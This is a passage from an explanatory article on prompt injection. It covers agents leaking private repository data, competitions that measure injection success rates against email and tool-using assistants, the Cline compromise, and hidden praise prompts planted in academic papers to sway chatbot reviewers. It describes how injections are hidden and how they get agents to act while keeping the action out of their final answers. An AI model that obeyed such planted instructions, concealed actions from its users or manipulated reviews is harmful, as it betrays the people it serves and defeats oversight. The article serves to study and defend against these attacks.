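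GitHub (2025) added a more limited protection in August. Its server began checking tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens, so that it could block them before they leaked. This check would probably have missed the information in the demonstration, because a salary or a plan to move abroad doesn't look like an access token.

In December 2025, GitHub added two further protections. One removes invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests. It is on by default, but would not have removed the visible request in the Pac-Man issue. The other, Lockdown mode, withholds public content from the agent unless the content's author has permission to change the repository's code. This would probably have stopped the demonstration, but users have to turn it on. It also prevents the agent from handling bug reports from the public, one of the main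 reasons to have an agent read issues. DevClass had called an earlier proposal for the same kind of filter "interesting but crude" for that reason.

### Why tools make the attack more serious

An agent can act on the instruction in the Pac-Man issue with the owner's permissions, so the pull request may already be public by the time the owner reads the final answer. If the issue had misled a chatbot that could only summarise text, the owner would have received a strange summary they could ignore, and the private information would not have leaked.

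An agent's final answer may also look normal after a successful attack. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a secret and asked it to summarise a web page. The software automatically added the page's title and description to the prompt, and these contained an instruction to send the secret to the attacker's server. The agent sent out data in about 89% of 480 runs. Checks on its final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks.

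The 89% applies to one small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, in an application that put the secret directly in the prompt, so it is not an estimate for commercial products. The finding about the final answer is more general, because checking only the answer cannot reveal a web request the agent made beforehand. Lan and colleagues found that limiting which internet addresses the agent could contact worked considerably better than defensive wording in the prompt.

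In both cases, the agent was a confused deputy. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". On this view, developers should expect that somebody will eventually mislead the model and decide what to let it do accordingly.

### What two competitions measured

Demonstrations can't show how hard an attack is, because researchers publish the attempt that worked. Two public competitions also recorded failed attempts. Both let people revise their attacks and try again, as real attackers can.

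#### LLMail-Inject

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a competition to attack a simulated email assistant. Participants wrote an email to an imaginary user. They succeeded if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences failed to stop it, and the assistant sent a particular message to a particular address. At the hardest level, that message had to include a confidential figure from another email. Injection by email also affects real products, and Microsoft has issued a vulnerability notice, CVE-2025-32711, for one such attack.

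The competition had two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, which contained 208,095 unique prompts. The organisers told them how the defences worked and which stages each submission had passed, but kept the system prompt and the exact name of the email tool secret. Failed attempts carried no penalty. Participants therefore adapted their attacks to the defences, and the organisers strengthened the defences in response in the second phase.

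In the first phase, fewer than 1% of submissions passed every stage. About 24,400 submissions got the assistant to send exactly the right email, but the defences detected roughly 21,400 of these (seven out of eight). Wording forceful enough to make the model comply also seems to have been easier to detect.

The share of successful submissions says little about a persistent attacker, since a team that failed 500 times and then succeeded had still won. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also counted the share of teams that eventually solved a level, and how many submissions those teams made before their first success:

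| Defence | Teams that succeeded at the hardest level (GPT-4o-mini) | Average submissions before first success (all levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier trained to detect injections | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting, which marks the emails as data and tells the model not to obey them | 52.9% | Not reported |
| TaskTracker, which looks for a change of task in a model's internal activity | 44.0% | 159 |
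| A second language model acting as judge | 31.8% | 506 |
| All of these together | 16.6% | Not reported |

The averages leave out teams that never succeeded, and the counts behind them vary widely. Even so, the difference between 89 and 506 submissions matters much more to an attacker who has to write each one by hand than to one who can automate the work.

In the second phase, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were active. That is a good result against attackers who knew what they were facing. But the organisers had changed several defences at once, so they couldn't tell which change helped. The second phase also used only the two simpler ways of retrieving emails.

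#### IPI Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. The researchers' three-week competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, had 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Excluding duplicates, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

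Most scenarios required the attacker to both cause a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. If this works, the user receives a plausible summary and misses the deadline.

Participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of injection and knew which action they had to cause. They could also read the agent's reply and try again before submitting an attack for judging. This let them adapt to each model. Unlike LLMail-Inject, the competition was not designed to compare separate detectors.

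Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper, but the organisers hid the models' names from participants, which makes the ranking more credible.

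Attackers kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, with no sign that they were running out of ideas. Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. The researchers suggest that the attacks on Claude exploited a more general weakness in how models follow instructions.

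Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because real attackers would know less about the conversation. The participants' extra knowledge raised the rates, and most of the models ran without their extended reasoning mode, which may have made them easier to mislead. But the rates also count every failed attempt by beginners, which lowered them, so an expert with a tested attack might do better than 0.5%.

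### Results for newer models

The IPI Arena rates are for models from 2025. The organisers have since repeated the competition with newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also replayed attacks from the competition, unchanged, against later models. Of these attacks, 22.8% succeeded against GPT-5, even with its reasoning set to high. On older benchmarks of attacks on agents, which use fixed wording, at most 0.2% succeeded against it. This suggests that those benchmarks greatly understated what people could achieve with ordinary persuasion, such as an email that reads like a reminder from a busy colleague.

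To test new attacks, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write 500 prompts based on techniques from the competition. Each prompt got one attempt, with no revision after failure. Ninety worked on GPT-5.4-mini (18%) and ten on GPT-5.2 (2%). The researchers caution that these rates don't measure how vulnerable either model would be to an attacker who kept trying.

*AgentCanary* (June 2026) also used fixed attack templates. For the "Important" template, it reports rates of 24.9% and 27.1% for two versions of Qwen 3.5 and 37.0% for GLM-4.7-Flash.

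These percentages can't be ranked against each other:

| Test | Did the attacks adapt? | Attempts allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject, first phase | Yes, to disclosed defences | Repeated, without penalty | Under 1% of submissions |
| IPI Arena | Yes, to the model's replies | Repeated, without penalty for unsubmitted attempts | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
| LLMail-Inject attacks replayed on GPT-5 | No | No revision | 22.8% |
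| New attacks written by GPT-5.4 | No | One per prompt | 18% on GPT-5.4-mini, 2% on GPT-5.2 |
| *AgentCanary* | No | Fixed templates | 24.9% to 37.0% |

Differences in what each test counted mostly explain why the adaptive competitions produced some of the lowest figures, even if adaptive attackers are more dangerous. The competitions included all the failures that came before a success, while the replays started with attacks that somebody had already refined. The first phase of LLMail-Inject also required an attack to get past a defence, while the replays tested only the model.

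### Injected text on the public web

In a study published in April 2026, researchers at Google looked for prompt injections that people were already using outside competitions. They searched for common injection phrases in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. They then used Gemini to judge the intent of each match and reviewed the results by hand. The review was necessary because most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection.

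Many of the remaining cases were pranks, such as invisible instructions for an assistant to change its tone. Some website owners wanted AI systems to recommend their business, add helpful context to summaries or leave their site. A few cases were attempts to steal data or delete files, but these were crude, and several appeared to be experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could represent only a few pages. The search also excluded most social media and could miss injections with unfamiliar wording.

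Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's findings with those of the security company Forcepoint. Neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites and took this as a sign of organised tools. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another security company, Zscaler, had found websites with hidden text designed to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

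All of these are detections of injected text. They show that people are trying the attack, and in Zscaler's case that some want money, but not that an agent obeyed or that anybody lost anything.

### Cline: a confirmed compromise

The evidence of harm is much stronger for Cline, a coding assistant. On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that this version was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on users' computers. Cline found no malicious code and no theft of user data.

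The weakness dated from 21 December 2025, when Cline set up a Claude-based agent to sort incoming GitHub issues. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands on the machine where it worked. It had limited permissions on GitHub and could not change Cline's code, but it shared temporary storage with the automated process that published new versions. An attacker who controlled the agent could leave altered files in that storage, and the publishing process, which had access to the credentials, might then use those files.

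Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and received no answer. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. But while replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong one, so the exposed credential still worked eight days later.

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) describes recovering a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown account had opened the issue on 28 January, twelve days before Khan's publication, with an instruction to the agent in the title. Bargury concludes that the attacker had probably found Khan's earlier tests in a public copy of the repository. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan denies having tested the flaw on Cline's own repository.

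The compromise is certain, and prompt injection probably caused it. The injected issue, the exposed credential and the unauthorised release fit together well, and Bargury attributes the credential's theft to the injection with high confidence. But SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker stole the credential.

Opening the issue was enough to start Cline's agent, whereas the owner in the Pac-Man demonstration had to ask the agent to do something. There was also no approval step at which a person might have noticed the problem. In its post-mortem, Cline compares the arrangement to letting every GitHub user run commands on its machine. The company has since removed the agent, and says any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and will not be able to run commands. It has also replaced its long-lived publishing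 credentials with a system that ties each release to a specific, verifiable run of its publishing process.

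## Hidden-instruction injection: prompts concealed in academic papers

In hidden-instruction injection, the attacker conceals the text from human readers. Anyone could read the issue title that started Cline's agent and the request in the Pac-Man repository. In the best-documented case of hidden instructions, researchers concealed requests for praise in their academic papers, in case reviewers gave them to a chatbot.

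Journals and conferences choose what to publish through peer review, in which other researchers assess each submission's strengths and weaknesses and often score it. The large machine-learning conferences struggle to find enough reviewers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, NeurIPS, received more than 21,000 papers in 2025. It also cites a survey in which over half of researchers used AI tools for peer review, often against the rules.

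### The discovery in July 2025

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) revealed hidden prompts in 17 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* dates Nikkei's report to 1 July. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University. Most of the papers were in computer science. The prompts were one to three sentences long and hidden in white or extremely small type.

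Other searches found similar numbers of papers. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 on 7 July. *Nature* also found 18, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, but linked them to 44 institutions in 11 countries. Nikkei Asia had reported 30 fewer institutions a few weeks earlier, but it counted only the lead authors' institutions, while *Nature* seems to have counted every author's. The higher figure therefore probably doesn't mean that the practice had spread.

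Lin sorted the 18 prompts by purpose. Ten were requests for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two for both. The other three gave the model an outline of the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Several papers by different authors used identical wording, which suggests to Lin that people were copying from one another. One possible origin is a November 2024 social media post by Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, who suggested hiding "some extra guidance for the LLM" in papers.

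The number of such papers could be much higher. Lin searched for known phrases, so the search would have missed prompts worded differently. Authors could also have put a prompt in the copy they sent to a conference and removed it before posting the paper. Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites, but this doesn't show how common the practice was in confidential submissions.

#### Explanations and responses

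The authors who spoke to Nikkei Asia disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. An associate professor at KAIST called the hidden prompt "inappropriate" and said the paper, due to appear at the machine-learning conference ICML, would be withdrawn. KAIST said it had not known about the prompts, did not tolerate them and would write guidelines on the use of AI. A Waseda professor defended the practice as a check on "lazy reviewers" who use AI at conferences that ban it.

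Later in July, *Scientists hide messages in papers to game AI peer review* (Gibney, 2025) reported in *Nature* that some of the papers would be withdrawn from preprint servers. *Smithsonian* magazine adds that several were pulled from conferences and that arXiv received requests to remove some.

Conferences then changed their rules. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, published a policy in August 2025 for its 2026 meeting. Li and colleagues report that the policy classifies hidden instructions to LLMs as research misconduct. ICLR also requires authors and reviewers to disclose their use of LLMs and holds them responsible for the output.

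ICML instead set up two reviewing policies for 2026. Under its *LLM Policy*, Policy A bans LLMs from every stage of reviewing, while Policy B lets reviewers use them for limited purposes, such as understanding a paper. Among publishers, Elsevier forbids AI in peer review, but Springer Nature allows some use.

### How unseen text reaches the model

A PDF stores characters together with instructions for drawing them, such as their position, size and colour. A person who opens the file sees only the drawn page. Software that prepares a document for a language model often extracts the characters without drawing the page, including any that are invisible on it.

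Whether a hidden prompt reaches the model can depend on the software a reviewer uses. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, put white text and tiny text in test papers and checked which tools picked it up. ChatGPT's website and PyMuPDF, a widely used text-extraction program, passed on both kinds. Google's Gemini website passed on neither, apparently because it read the pages as images. Mistral OCR picked up the hidden text from a PDF but not from an image of the same page.

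The extracted text then joins the user's request in the prompt, where the model may treat it as an instruction. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, uploaded Word files, each containing one of four added instructions, to seven chatbots and asked for a summary. Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed all four instructions, two other services followed some, and Claude Sonnet 4 and ChatGPT-4o ignored them all.

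Lian and colleagues did not use formatting to hide these instructions, but their results are relevant to hidden text too. A model can receive an instruction without following it, so finding one in a paper doesn't show that it affected a review.

### Why the clean paper has to be tested too

To measure the effect of hidden text, researchers need a baseline, which is a review of the same paper without the text. The following scores are invented:

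| Invented paper | Score without hidden text | Score with hidden text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.8 | 8.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 5.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 9.7 | 10.0 | 0.3 |

Papers A and B both scored 8 with the hidden text, but the text made a large difference only to B's score. If repeated reviews of an unchanged paper typically vary by half a point, the 0.2-point difference for A could be chance. Paper C was already within 0.3 points of the maximum, so even a very effective prompt could not have added more than that.

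The baseline also has to use the same model and the same request for a review. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5-mini gave 50% of a set of ICLR papers a score of 8 when it had reference papers for comparison. The share fell to 7% when the researchers told it to act as the most critical reviewer on the committee. None of these papers contained hidden text. An experiment that changed the request and added a hidden prompt at the same time could not separate the two effects.

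### Testing the prompts from real papers

Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, began with a prompt that an author had actually used, which asked for a positive review with no negatives. They asked GPT-4o to review two papers that ICLR had rejected, each five times without the prompt and five times with it. The first paper's average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7, and the second's stayed at 8. The reviews made with the prompt still listed weaknesses.

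The model praised the rejected papers even without the hidden prompt. If the researchers had tested only the altered versions, they might have credited the prompt for the scores of 8 and 8.7. The model had also read the prompt, because it said yes when they asked whether the paper contained a hidden instruction.

They then tested all five wordings reported from real papers, using the same two papers and four requests for a review, with ten repetitions. None had a measurable effect on the scores. This is good evidence about GPT-4o and these two papers, but both papers started with high scores, which left little room for an increase. Collu and colleagues go further and conclude that the discovered prompts "did not meaningfully affect the peer-review process". Their experiment can't establish that, because nobody knows which models the real reviewers used.

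Their own prompts were much more effective. The main experiment used 26 rejected ICLR papers. Four researchers wrote the kind of request they would give a chatbot if they were short of time, and GPT-4o reviewed each paper ten times with each request, both with and without hidden text. Papers without hidden text averaged 7.93 out of 10. One hidden prompt raised the average to 9.79 and another to 9.01, and both increases were statistically significant.

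The researchers worded these prompts as the reviewer's own wish or as a role for the model to play, and added markers like those that open a user's message. Collu and colleagues think the discovered prompts failed because they contradicted the reviewer's request and lacked such markers. The results on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 depended heavily on whether the markers suited the model.

The team ran the tests by hand through the chatbots' ordinary websites, as a hurried reviewer would. This made the experiment realistic but limited its size. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

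### Which parts of a review can change

Zhu and colleagues used many more papers, 991 from ICLR 2023 and 450 from NeurIPS 2022, and looked at the content of the reviews as well as the scores. They compared the original human reviews, GPT-5-mini's reviews of the clean papers, and its reviews of the same papers with hidden instructions.

A general instruction to be positive had a small effect:

| Reviews | Average score |
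|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.70 |
| GPT-5-mini, clean papers | 6.86 |
| GPT-5-mini, papers with the general instruction | 7.21 |

The model scored papers with hidden text 1.51 points higher than human reviewers did. Only 0.35 of this came from the hidden text, and the rest came from the model's usual tendency to give higher scores than humans. The topics of the strengths and weaknesses barely changed. Repeating the instruction up to nine times in a paper made almost no difference.

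Narrower instructions had a larger effect than the general one. When instructed to award 10 out of 10, GPT-5-mini did so for 30% of the papers. It had never given a 10 to a clean paper or to one with the general instruction, so leniency is unlikely to explain the result. It also complied in 30% of cases when instructed to list only one weakness. The older GPT-4o-mini was easier to manipulate, complying in nearly 57% of cases with the instruction to award a 10 and 81% with the instruction to list one weakness.

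A dishonest author may benefit more from a shorter list of weaknesses than from a perfect score, which could make an editor suspicious. A review with an ordinary score and one mild criticism looks normal. Zhu and colleagues tested only computer-science papers and relied mainly on one model, so their percentages may not apply to other fields or chatbots.

### A test with favourable and unfavourable instructions

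Keuper used 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and ten models. Each model reviewed every paper three times: with no added text, with a sentence calling the paper good and asking for high scores, and with a sentence calling it bad and asking for low ones. The table shows the share of reviews that recommended at least borderline acceptance, for six of the models:

| Model | No added sentence | Favourable sentence | Unfavourable sentence |
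|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Among the human reviews, 43% were favourable. With the favourable sentence, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share was 100%, only six percentage points above its baseline of 94%. The unfavourable sentence reduced that share to zero, which shows much more clearly how far the text could influence the model. Ministral 8B seemed almost unaffected by the favourable sentence, but the unfavourable one cut its share by more than half. An experiment that only tried to raise scores would not have shown these drops.

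More than half of the scores from Llama and DeepSeek were values that the review form didn't allow, such as 4. Keuper suspects that a general difficulty in following instructions caused both these invalid scores and the models' failure to act on the added sentence. Their low figures therefore don't show that they resisted the attack.

In the main experiment, Keuper placed the sentence at the start of the user's message, just before the paper's extracted text, rather than hiding it inside the PDF. The user's own words would normally appear in that position. The experiment therefore measures the effect of an instruction that has already reached the model and is in a favourable position. Keuper also notes that the models' training data may have included the papers and their reviews.

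### Models from 2026

Li and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the study by Zhu and colleagues, extended it to 12 models. The newest was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from May 2026. Each model reviewed 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025, with and without a hidden instruction to give only a positive review. The instruction was in an altered font, so people saw harmless words where software extracted the instruction.

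To leave room for an increase, the researchers measured the effect only on papers that the same model had scored below 8 when they were clean. They counted how many of these papers received a higher score with the instruction, and how many reached 8, which ICLR's scale labels "accept":

| Model | Score rose | Score reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.8% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0% | 70.9% |
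| GPT-4o-mini | 67.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 1.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was also fairly resistant, raising its score for 8.8% to 13.3% of papers, depending on the conference. But newer models were not always safer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite raised its score for 73.6% to 78.6% of papers, about the same as the Gemini model released a year earlier.

Some of the smaller increases may be due to chance. When researchers select papers for their low first scores, some will score higher on a second review even if nothing has changed. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by using the models' least random setting, but they acknowledge that commercial services can still vary slightly. Reviewing each clean paper a second time would show how much of GPT-5.4's 9.5% is ordinary variation. The differences between Gemini and GPT-5.4 are far too large to be due to chance.

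The number of low-scoring papers also differed between models. Llama 3.3 70B raised its score for 100% of them at NeurIPS, but that was only about 20 papers. GPT-5.4 had scored at least 88% of the clean papers below 8 at every conference. Li and colleagues tested one way of hiding text, mostly with one instruction, and did not test any defences.

#### Three results for the same model

Three of these studies tested GPT-5-mini, with very different results. Keuper's favourable sentence raised the model's rate of positive recommendations from 54% to 100%. In Zhu and colleagues' study, a general instruction added 0.35 points to its average score. Li and colleagues found that the model raised its score for 10% to 20% of low-scoring papers.

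These results are compatible because the experiments differed. Keuper put the sentence at the start of the user's message, while the other two teams put theirs inside the paper. Zhu and colleagues also gave the model reference papers and told it to be critical. The wording of the instructions and the measures of success differed too. A claim that GPT-5-mini "resists" or "obeys" hidden prompts means little without these details.

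The studies also show that the prompts from real papers could have worked on some reviewers' chatbots. Li and colleagues tested prompts with almost the same wording as several of the discovered ones, and these had large effects on GPT-4o-mini and the Gemini models. But nobody has shown that a hidden prompt got a particular paper accepted.

Authors may benefit from a model's lenient scoring even without hidden text. When Zhu and colleagues applied a minimum acceptance score to GPT-5-mini's reviews of clean papers, 479 of the 500 that ICLR had rejected would have passed. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) argues that authors can game AI reviewers by changing only a paper's presentation. Removing hidden text would protect an AI reviewer from hidden instructions, but it wouldn't make the model a good judge of research.

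### Is hidden text a legitimate trap?

The Waseda professor's defence has some appeal. If a conference bans LLMs, text that only an LLM reads will never affect a reviewer who follows the rules. Timothée Poisot, a biologist at the University of Montreal, had received a review that still contained a chatbot's introductory sentence. His first reaction to the hidden prompts was that they were "brilliant", because reviewers who used AI were not playing fair either.

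Lin replies that a real trap would not benefit the person who set it. Teachers who suspect students of using chatbots sometimes hide an instruction in an assignment to include odd words such as "Frankenstein" and "banana". The words reveal that a student used a chatbot but don't improve the essay's grade. An author could similarly hide an instruction to review a different paper. The 18 prompts Lin found asked for praise or acceptance.

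The experiments give another reason to doubt the defence. A trap has to produce something an honest reviewer would be unlikely to write, but human reviewers write positive reviews, and chatbots often do so without any hidden prompt. A positive review would benefit the author but wouldn't be evidence that the reviewer had broken a rule. The defence also doesn't apply where a conference allows reviewers to use LLMs.

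Lin calls the hidden requests a "questionable research practice", a category less serious than fabricating data. Lin bases this judgement on the concealment and the self-serving wording, so it doesn't require proof of what each author intended. Some may have copied the text without much thought. ICLR is stricter and treats hidden instructions as misconduct.

Collu and colleagues separate three aims an author might have: to get a better review, to stop a chatbot from writing one, or to detect that a reviewer used a chatbot. They consider detection ethical and think authors should know if an LLM helped review their work. In their tests on GPT-4o, an instruction to use look-alike letters from another alphabet left a detectable mark in 78% of reviews, while an instruction to mention an irrelevant theorem worked in 35%.

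An author who sets even a neutral trap might break a conference rule against hidden instructions, and would have a personal interest in getting a harsh review thrown out. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) propose in *ChatGPT* that editors set the trap instead.

#### The trap at ICML

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) describes how ICML's organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper in 2026, telling an LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. They chose the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. The phrases didn't make the review more or less favourable.

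The ICML organisers acted only against reviewers who had agreed to Policy A, the complete ban. The trap identified 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews. A person checked each one. ICML removed these reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the reviewers responsible for them had broken the ban. The organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001.

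Technically, this is the same kind of attack as the requests for praise, but the organisers were enforcing a rule the reviewers had accepted, and the wording gave no author an advantage. The results also show that hidden instructions can affect real reviews, which laboratory tests could not establish.

The 1% figure doesn't measure how many reviewers used LLMs. Most of the models ICML tested beforehand followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always, and a reviewer could remove the phrases or rewrite the text. The method was also public for almost the entire review period. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may have caught only the most careless cases, in which a reviewer uploaded the PDF and pasted the chatbot's answer into the review form.

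## What the cases share and where they differ

ICML's organisers and the authors who asked for praise hid text in papers in much the same way, but only the authors stood to gain a better review. Knowing the technique is therefore not enough to classify an attack. The four questions asked of each case separate them more clearly:

| Case | Component misled | Attacker | Rule broken | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
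| LiteLLM's key check | Database | Outsider without a valid key | Callers may supply data, not commands | Parameterised query |
| Lilli's search histories | Access check | Outsider | Each employee's searches are private | Checks on who is calling and what they may see |
| Job marketplace chatbot (experiment) | Model | User, or author of a stored advert | The developer's ban on changing data | Read-only database account and checks on each query |
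| Bing Chat's instructions | Model | User | Microsoft's instruction to keep its rules confidential | None that is complete, so keep secrets out of the prompt |
| Anthropic's public test | Model and its classifiers | User | Anthropic's ban on help with chemical weapons | Better classifiers, which make success rarer |
| Pac-Man issue on GitHub | Model | Third-party author | Strangers may not read private repositories | Limits on what the agent can reach in one session |
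| Requests for praise in papers | Model | Third-party author | Authors may not steer their own reviews | Giving the model only the text a reader can see |

LiteLLM's database and Lilli's server were vulnerable because their developers had left out a step that such software can perform reliably. A database keeps a value out of the command if the code sends the two separately, and a server can look up who owns a record. Adding the missing step closes that particular hole, however an attacker words the request.

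Developers have no equivalent step to add in the cases where the model was misled. Anthropic's newer classifiers reduced the number of successful jailbreaks but did not end them. The measures for GitHub and the job marketplace limit what a misled model can do, but they don't make it harder to mislead. Removing hidden text from a paper fully blocks requests hidden that way, but the author could make the same request in visible text.

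The attacker's position also affects which defences are relevant. A login requirement would have kept CodeWall's agent out of Lilli's open endpoints. It doesn't stop an employee from jailbreaking an assistant they are allowed to use, or a supplier from planting an instruction in an invoice, which requires no login. Blocking suspicious accounts is also of limited use, because the account may belong to the victim. Anthropic can investigate a customer who keeps triggering its classifiers, because that customer is probably the attacker, but in the GitHub demonstration the victim's account fetched the private data.

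The rule matters too, because whoever set it can sometimes withdraw it. If Microsoft had published Bing Chat's instructions, as xAI does with Grok's, Liu would have had nothing to leak. The owner of a private repository doesn't have that option.

### Faults, outcomes, rules and routes

The five names in the usual list of attacks look like five answers to one question, but they describe different things.

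SQL injection and API vulnerabilities are named after faults in software. LiteLLM's query was faulty whether or not anyone exploited it, and a programmer could have found the mistake by reading the code. Prompt leaking is defined by its outcome, so any method of getting the instructions counts. A jailbreak is defined by the rule it breaks, which must be a safety rule set by the model's maker. Indirect prompt injection is defined by its route, through content a third party wrote, and it could result in a leaked salary or a flattering review.

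One incident can therefore have several of these names. Lilli had an SQL injection flaw and missing access checks, which together exposed the assistant's instructions to outsiders, so three of the five names apply. The issue title that started Cline's agent was an indirect prompt injection, but the attacker also needed an ordinary mistake, which was that the agent shared storage with the publishing process. If people count each incident under only one name, their totals will depend on which names they choose.

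Recording each property separately avoids this problem. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on language models by entry point (training data or prompt), by phase (while the model is learning or in use) and by how much the attacker knows about the model. These three properties don't distinguish the cases in the table, however. Bing Chat's leak, the jailbreaks in Anthropic's test and the Pac-Man issue all entered through the prompt of a model in use, and none required access to the model's internals.

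Villa and colleagues also count changes to the system prompt as prompt-based attacks, so rewriting Lilli's instructions through the database would be one. Their categories would help a developer decide whether to protect the training data or the inputs. A developer choosing between correcting a query and narrowing permissions needs to know which component failed and who wrote the text.

### Between the database and the model

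In two of the cases, a weakness in one component gave the attacker influence over another.

According to CodeWall, the SQL injection flaw at McKinsey would have let an attacker use the database to read or rewrite the instructions that Lilli's model received.

In the job marketplace that Pedro and colleagues built, the failure began with the model, which turned a visitor's plain-English request into a valid command to delete a table.

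Both attacks depended on database access broader than the task required. An account that could only save and look up searches could not have accessed Lilli's instructions, and a read-only account could not have run the marketplace's delete command. Narrower permissions don't fix either weakness, but they reduce the damage whether the attack starts in the database or in the model.

### How far the comparison with SQL injection holds

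In the December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C places SQL injection in a family of flaws in which a computer executes data as instructions. The family includes cross-site scripting, in which text from one visitor to a website runs as code in another visitor's browser, and the buffer overflow, in which input overruns the memory set aside for it and the computer may run it as code. The remedies for all of these keep data and instructions apart. Parameterised queries do this in a database, and some ARM processors can tag memory with its purpose and enforce the tags.

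Current language models have no such boundary to enforce. Developers can try to detect injected text, train the model to prioritize genuine instructions, or mark which parts of the prompt are data. David C argues that all three add a distinction to a technology that only predicts the next token.

David C worries most that security teams who think of prompt injection as a new kind of SQL injection will expect a complete fix, and may buy a product marketed as one. David C advises distrusting such marketing. If an application can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

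Prompt injection could follow the same course as SQL injection, but without a fix equivalent to parameterised queries. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected their queries. It took a decade of breaches to bring about safer defaults. The flaw is now rare in websites, though LiteLLM and Lilli both had it in 2026.

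#### The confusable deputy

David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy. If a server returns the garage's invoice to the bakery's employee, they only need to make it check the invoice's owner, which the database records.

An agent that reads a stranger's text poses a harder problem, because no database records what the person it works for would want. Lan and colleagues point out that the usual confusion is over whom a program is serving, while with an agent it is over what that person intended. The GitHub agent was working for the repository's owner throughout, but it carried out a stranger's request that the owner would not have wanted.

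One way around this is to stop relying on the model to judge intent. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, after reading the Pac-Man issue, the GitHub agent could have done only what the stranger could do, so it could not have opened private repositories. Cline's agent could not have run commands after reading an issue from an unknown account.

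The rule is safe but can block legitimate requests. In the bookkeeping service, the assistant would lose its email tool as soon as it opened a supplier's invoice, even if the employee had asked it to email the bakery's accountant the amount due.

#### Is the argument too pessimistic?

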